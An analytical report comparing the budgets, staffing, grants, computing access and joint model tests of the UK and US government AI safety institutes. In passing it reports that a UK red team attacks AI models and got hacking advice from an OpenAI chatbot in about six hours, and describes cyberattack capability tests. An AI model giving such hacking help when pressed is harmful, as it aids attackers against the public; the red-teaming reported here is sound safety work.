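In October 2026 the new chancellor, John Healey, added £120 million to the UK institute's funding. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) gives the sum but not the period it covers. If it covers the three financial years from April 2027, the institute's funding will average £100 million a year. The increase was part of an AI package that Koopman's *Budget 2026* (2026) put at more than £700 million.

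The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article from before Healey's announcement, gives £360 million for the British institute alongside the roughly $10 million that the US institute would receive "this year". This 48-fold difference overstates the annual gap, because the £360 million must cover several years. DSIT's allocations for the five years to 2029/30 total only £306 million, so the larger figure presumably includes earlier money.

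### Where one-eighth comes from

ABC News published the Associated Press's estimate of one-eighth in November 2026 without showing the calculation, but it is easy to reconstruct. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* converted £120 million to $161 million in October 2026, a rate of about $1.34 to the pound. At that rate, £60 million is $80.5 million, or about eight times $10 million. The American share would be about one-ninth with the older figure of £66 million, and about one-thirteenth with £100 million a year.

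The next table also adjusts for the size of the two countries. It assumes about 69 million people and $4 trillion in yearly output for the United Kingdom, and about 340 million people and $31 trillion for the United States.

| Measure | UK institute, 2026/27 | US institute, at $10 million | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly funding | $80.5 million | $10 million | 8 |
| Per resident | $1.17 | 3 cents | 40 |
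| Per $1 million of national output | $20 | 32 cents | 62 |

The larger ratios are a poor guide to what the US institute needs, because testing a model for its ability to plan a cyberattack costs about the same whether the country has 69 million people or 340 million. The plain ratio of eight is the best of the three for comparing what the two institutes can do, while the other two are better measures of effort. To match Britain per resident, Congress would have to provide about $400 million a year, and to match it relative to output, more than $600 million. Jay Obernolte has asked for $100 million, more than anyone else in Congress.

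The administration's FY2027 request would narrow the gap considerably by giving the US institute $27 million. That is a third of the UK institute's current budget, but it would be only about a fifth if the UK budget rises to £100 million.

Canada's government committed C$50 million over five years when it launched its institute in November 2024. That is about US$7 million a year, somewhat less than the US budget line, though Canada has an eighth of the population. Australia, France, India, Japan and Singapore have similar bodies, but governments count their costs too differently for a ranking to mean much.

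### Grants and computing

The UK institute gives part of its money away, so its £60 million isn't all for running costs. It has announced three main grant programmes:

- In May 2024 the government announced £8.5 million for research on protecting society from AI risks, in the UK government's *Tech Secretary unveils £8.5 million research funding set to break new grounds*. Quinn, in *UK Gov Scheme Launched to Boost AI Safety Research*, described a first phase of £4 million for around 20 projects.
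- A £5 million Challenge Fund offers up to £200,000 per project for work on AI security, according to the UK government.
- The Alignment Project pays for research on making AI systems behave as their developers intend. The AI Security Institute's *Announcing the Alignment Project* (2025) put the fund at over £15 million, and its grants have ranged from £50,000 to £1 million.

Together these come to at least £28.5 million. Spread over three years, that is £9.5 million a year, or about 16 percent of the current budget, which would leave about £50 million for everything else. This probably overstates the UK institute's cost, because the Alignment Project has other funders. Amazon's cloud business, for example, is offering up to £5 million in computing credits.

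The UK's AI Security Institute says it has priority access to more than £1.5 billion worth of public computing, through a national pool of AI supercomputers and a larger machine still to come. Other researchers share those computers, so the full £1.5 billion should not be added to the institute's budget. But if the institute used 1 percent of that capacity, it would be worth £15 million, a quarter of its yearly funding. NIST has not made public any comparable access for the US institute, which has about $680,000 a year left for computing in IFP's cost model.

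### Why Britain could commit the money

A British government with a majority in the House of Commons can be nearly certain that Parliament will approve the spending it proposes. The Treasury sets departments' budgets for several years in a Spending Review. Parliament still votes on spending every year, but MPs from the governing party almost never defeat their own government's plans. Sunak had a majority when he created the UK institute, and so did the Labour government that renewed its funding in 2025.

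American presidents of both parties have also asked for more funding, but Congress has not provided it so far. Healey announced his £120 million on 24 October 2026, four days before he presented his Budget. At the time, the US institute was in its fourth week of stopgap funding.

In DSIT's table, the UK institute has its own line, next to one for the National Measurement System, which funds the kind of measurement science that NIST does in America. The UK institute's £60 million is equal to 46 percent of the £131 million for measurement. The US institute's $10 million comes out of NIST's research money and is 1.2 percent of it. British ministers could triple the UK institute's budget without cancelling any measurement projects at their national laboratories, if they found the money elsewhere.

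Parliamentary rules are only part of the explanation. Congress can commit money for several years, as it did for semiconductors in 2022, but it has not wanted to do so for AI testing. Sunak wanted to make that commitment, and he took a personal interest in the work. In May 2023 he met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic and got them to agree to give his government early access to their models.

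Britain also had a reason to spend more. As TIME pointed out, its government has little jurisdiction over the most powerful AI companies, nearly all of which are American. A good testing team is one of the few ways it can influence them. The United States can regulate those companies directly if Congress chooses, so expertise inside government is less obviously its best source of influence. (It would need the expertise to regulate well, of course.)

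The British commitment also has weaknesses. DSIT warned that its figures were a guide, and said it might move money between years or withdraw it from disappointing programmes. In 2026, the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, abolished DSIT. Computer Weekly's *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham’s AI plans* reported that the UK institute would move to the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet. Lionel Tarassenko, an independent member of the Lords, feared a year of disruption, which he called "an eternity in AI".

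A statute might have slowed that move, but ministers have shown little interest in one. Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025) records that an MP asked in July 2025 whether the government would give the UK institute statutory powers. The junior minister Feryal Clark replied that existing regulators were best placed to oversee most AI systems. The UK institute has worked under three prime ministers from two parties without a law of its own. Like the US institute, it depends on continued political support for its money, but a British government can commit several years' funding in a single decision.

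Both institutes moved closer to their heads of government in 2026. The British government announced its change to Parliament, while the American arrangement is informal and known mostly from anonymous officials. Another sign of the UK institute's standing at the centre of government came on 30 November, when the Prime Minister's Office published a letter that the AI Security Institute (2026) had sent to Burnham the day before.

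### Staff, pay and published work

The UK institute had just over 30 technical researchers in spring 2024, according to the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report*. It now has more than 100, not counting its policy and operations teams, so The Star's figure of roughly 100 total employees is probably a little low or out of date. The UK institute has about four times as many people as the estimated American staff of 22 to 28, and eight times the funding.

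The UK institute evidently spends a lot on things other than salaries. Its staff, apart from senior leaders, can earn up to £145,000. If all 100 technical staff earned that much, and each cost 1.8 times their salary as in IFP's model of the US institute, they would cost about £26 million a year. That would leave more than half of the £60 million for other staff, grants, contracts and computing, which an office with $10 million has to give up first.

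The two institutes' pay limits are almost identical. At $1.34 to the pound, £145,000 is $194,500, within $1,000 of the usual American limit, though NIST can pay more for some senior posts. So the complaint that government can't match private salaries applies equally in London, where The Star found staff who had turned down packages worth millions at AI companies.

A bigger difference is that the US institute hires only American citizens, while the UK institute can recruit from both the British and American workforces. Xander Davies, a 25-year-old American who chose London over a technology job in San Francisco, leads a British team that attacks AI models to find their weaknesses.

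The UK institute has also had steadier leadership, though with some changes. Its director in May 2026, Adam Beaumont, was interim. Jade Leung, its chief technology officer and the prime minister's AI adviser, gave up both full-time posts at the end of September for personal reasons. She stayed on as vice-chair, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). No UK director appears to have been dismissed four days into the job, as a US director was.

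The UK's AI Security Institute has published a broader range of work than the US institute, which has concentrated on security testing and, in its public work, on Chinese models. By January 2025 the UK institute had tested 16 models, at least three of them before release. In 2026 it published findings on Anthropic's Mythos six days after the company announced the model. It also measured how far openly available models trail the best closed ones at cyberattacks. It found a gap of 4 to 7 months for two recent Chinese models, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. Another of its teams published a study in *Science* on how chatbots persuade people.

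Publication is an imperfect measure of what either body achieves. The UK institute also keeps many results private, citing security and companies' intellectual property, and it often doesn't say whether a company acted on its findings. TIME concluded in 2025 that the institute had yet to show that its tests made AI systems safer. The Star has since described companies trying to fix weaknesses that Davies's team reported, but the same team got hacking advice from OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours.

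### What the comparison leaves out

The $10 million is only part of what the United States spends on this work, but most of the other items are too small to close the gap of $70.5 million a year.

The table makes one adjustment at a time. The figure for borrowed staff is illustrative and assumes that other agencies lend the equivalent of 20 full-time experts at $350,000 each.

| Adjustment | Yearly amount | Share of the gap closed | UK-to-US ratio afterwards |
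|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 8.0 |
| Add the Technology Modernization Fund's money, as IFP counts it | $5 million | 7% | 5.4 |
| Add experts from other agencies | $7 million | 10% | 4.7 |
| Take grants out of the UK figure | $12.7 million | 18% | 6.8 |
| Add all of NIST's other AI work | $46 million | 65% | 1.4 |

The three smaller adjustments together close 35 percent of the gap and reduce the ratio to about three. That ratio still understates the difference, because the money from the Technology Modernization Fund was a single award and the US institute may also spend some of its own $10 million on grants.

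Adding NIST's other AI work nearly closes the gap, but this is misleading because much of that $46 million pays for general research and standards. The UK institute doesn't do that work, and other British bodies fund it separately, so a fair comparison would add their spending too.

The same problem arises with America's national laboratories, which do their own AI research. There seems to be no public figure for how much of it supports the institute's tests. Without any other adjustment, the ratio would fall to one only if the laboratories and other agencies contributed about $70 million a year more than their British equivalents. That is possible if one counts all federal work on AI and security, but the UK institute also recruits from and works with the intelligence services. Healey's package included £100 million for a laboratory on AI and biological threats and £70 million for a centre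 to find cyber weaknesses, both separate from the UK institute's £120 million.

American AI companies surely spend more on safety than either government does. Their work may leave fewer problems for a public tester to find, but it can't replace an outside check, and the UK institute benefits from it too because it tests the same companies' models. Sunak argued for having an institute because companies "can't be left to mark their own homework", and for that purpose company spending doesn't make up for any of the funding gap between the two institutes.

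After these adjustments, the UK institute has three to eight times as much funding as its US counterpart on the current budget. The new £120 million will widen the gap again unless Congress increases US funding.

### Joint tests and who pays for them

The US and British institutes agreed to work together when Britain launched its institute in November 2023. In late 2024 they jointly tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before the companies released them. They continued to work together after the US administration changed and both institutes were renamed, and in July 2026 they jointly assessed the Chinese model Kimi K3.

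That assessment suggests how the partners divide the work. Two months earlier, the UK institute had reported results for Anthropic's and OpenAI's models on the same kind of 32-step network attack, which would usually take a skilled human about 20 hours. The US institute was probably using a British test. Building a realistic network to attack takes months of specialist work, but testing another model on it is fairly cheap, so sharing one saves the US institute much of the cost.

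Britain also gives away Inspect, software that companies and other governments use to run AI evaluations. It funds research that the US institute could hardly pay for. The Alignment Project's £15 million is about $20 million, or two years of the American budget line.

Lack of money is only part of the reason the US institute leaves such work to others. When NIST asked for a larger budget for FY2027, it did not propose anything like the Alignment Project. Even with $80 million a year, the US institute would probably still do less research on persuasion or AI's effects on society, because the administration has given it a narrower mission.

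Congress arguably has little reason to match British spending on general tools and methods, because American officials can read the UK institute's published research, including its findings on Mythos, as easily as British officials can. This argument is weaker for tests that draw on secret knowledge, which each government guards, and for judging models that American agencies want to use in their own systems.

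The arrangement also depends on access that Britain doesn't control. Early on, British officials asked AI companies for model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and allow anyone who has them to run it. The companies refused, and the government settled for testing models on the companies' own computers, with a promise that the companies would not keep logs of the tests. Anthropic chose to give its Mythos model to the UK institute for safety testing, and to no other government body outside the United States. The Trump administration later placed export controls on Mythos, which suggests that the US government could also cut off a foreign tester. If it did, the larger British budget would be of little use for testing the most advanced American models, and the US institute would have to do the work with its existing staff.
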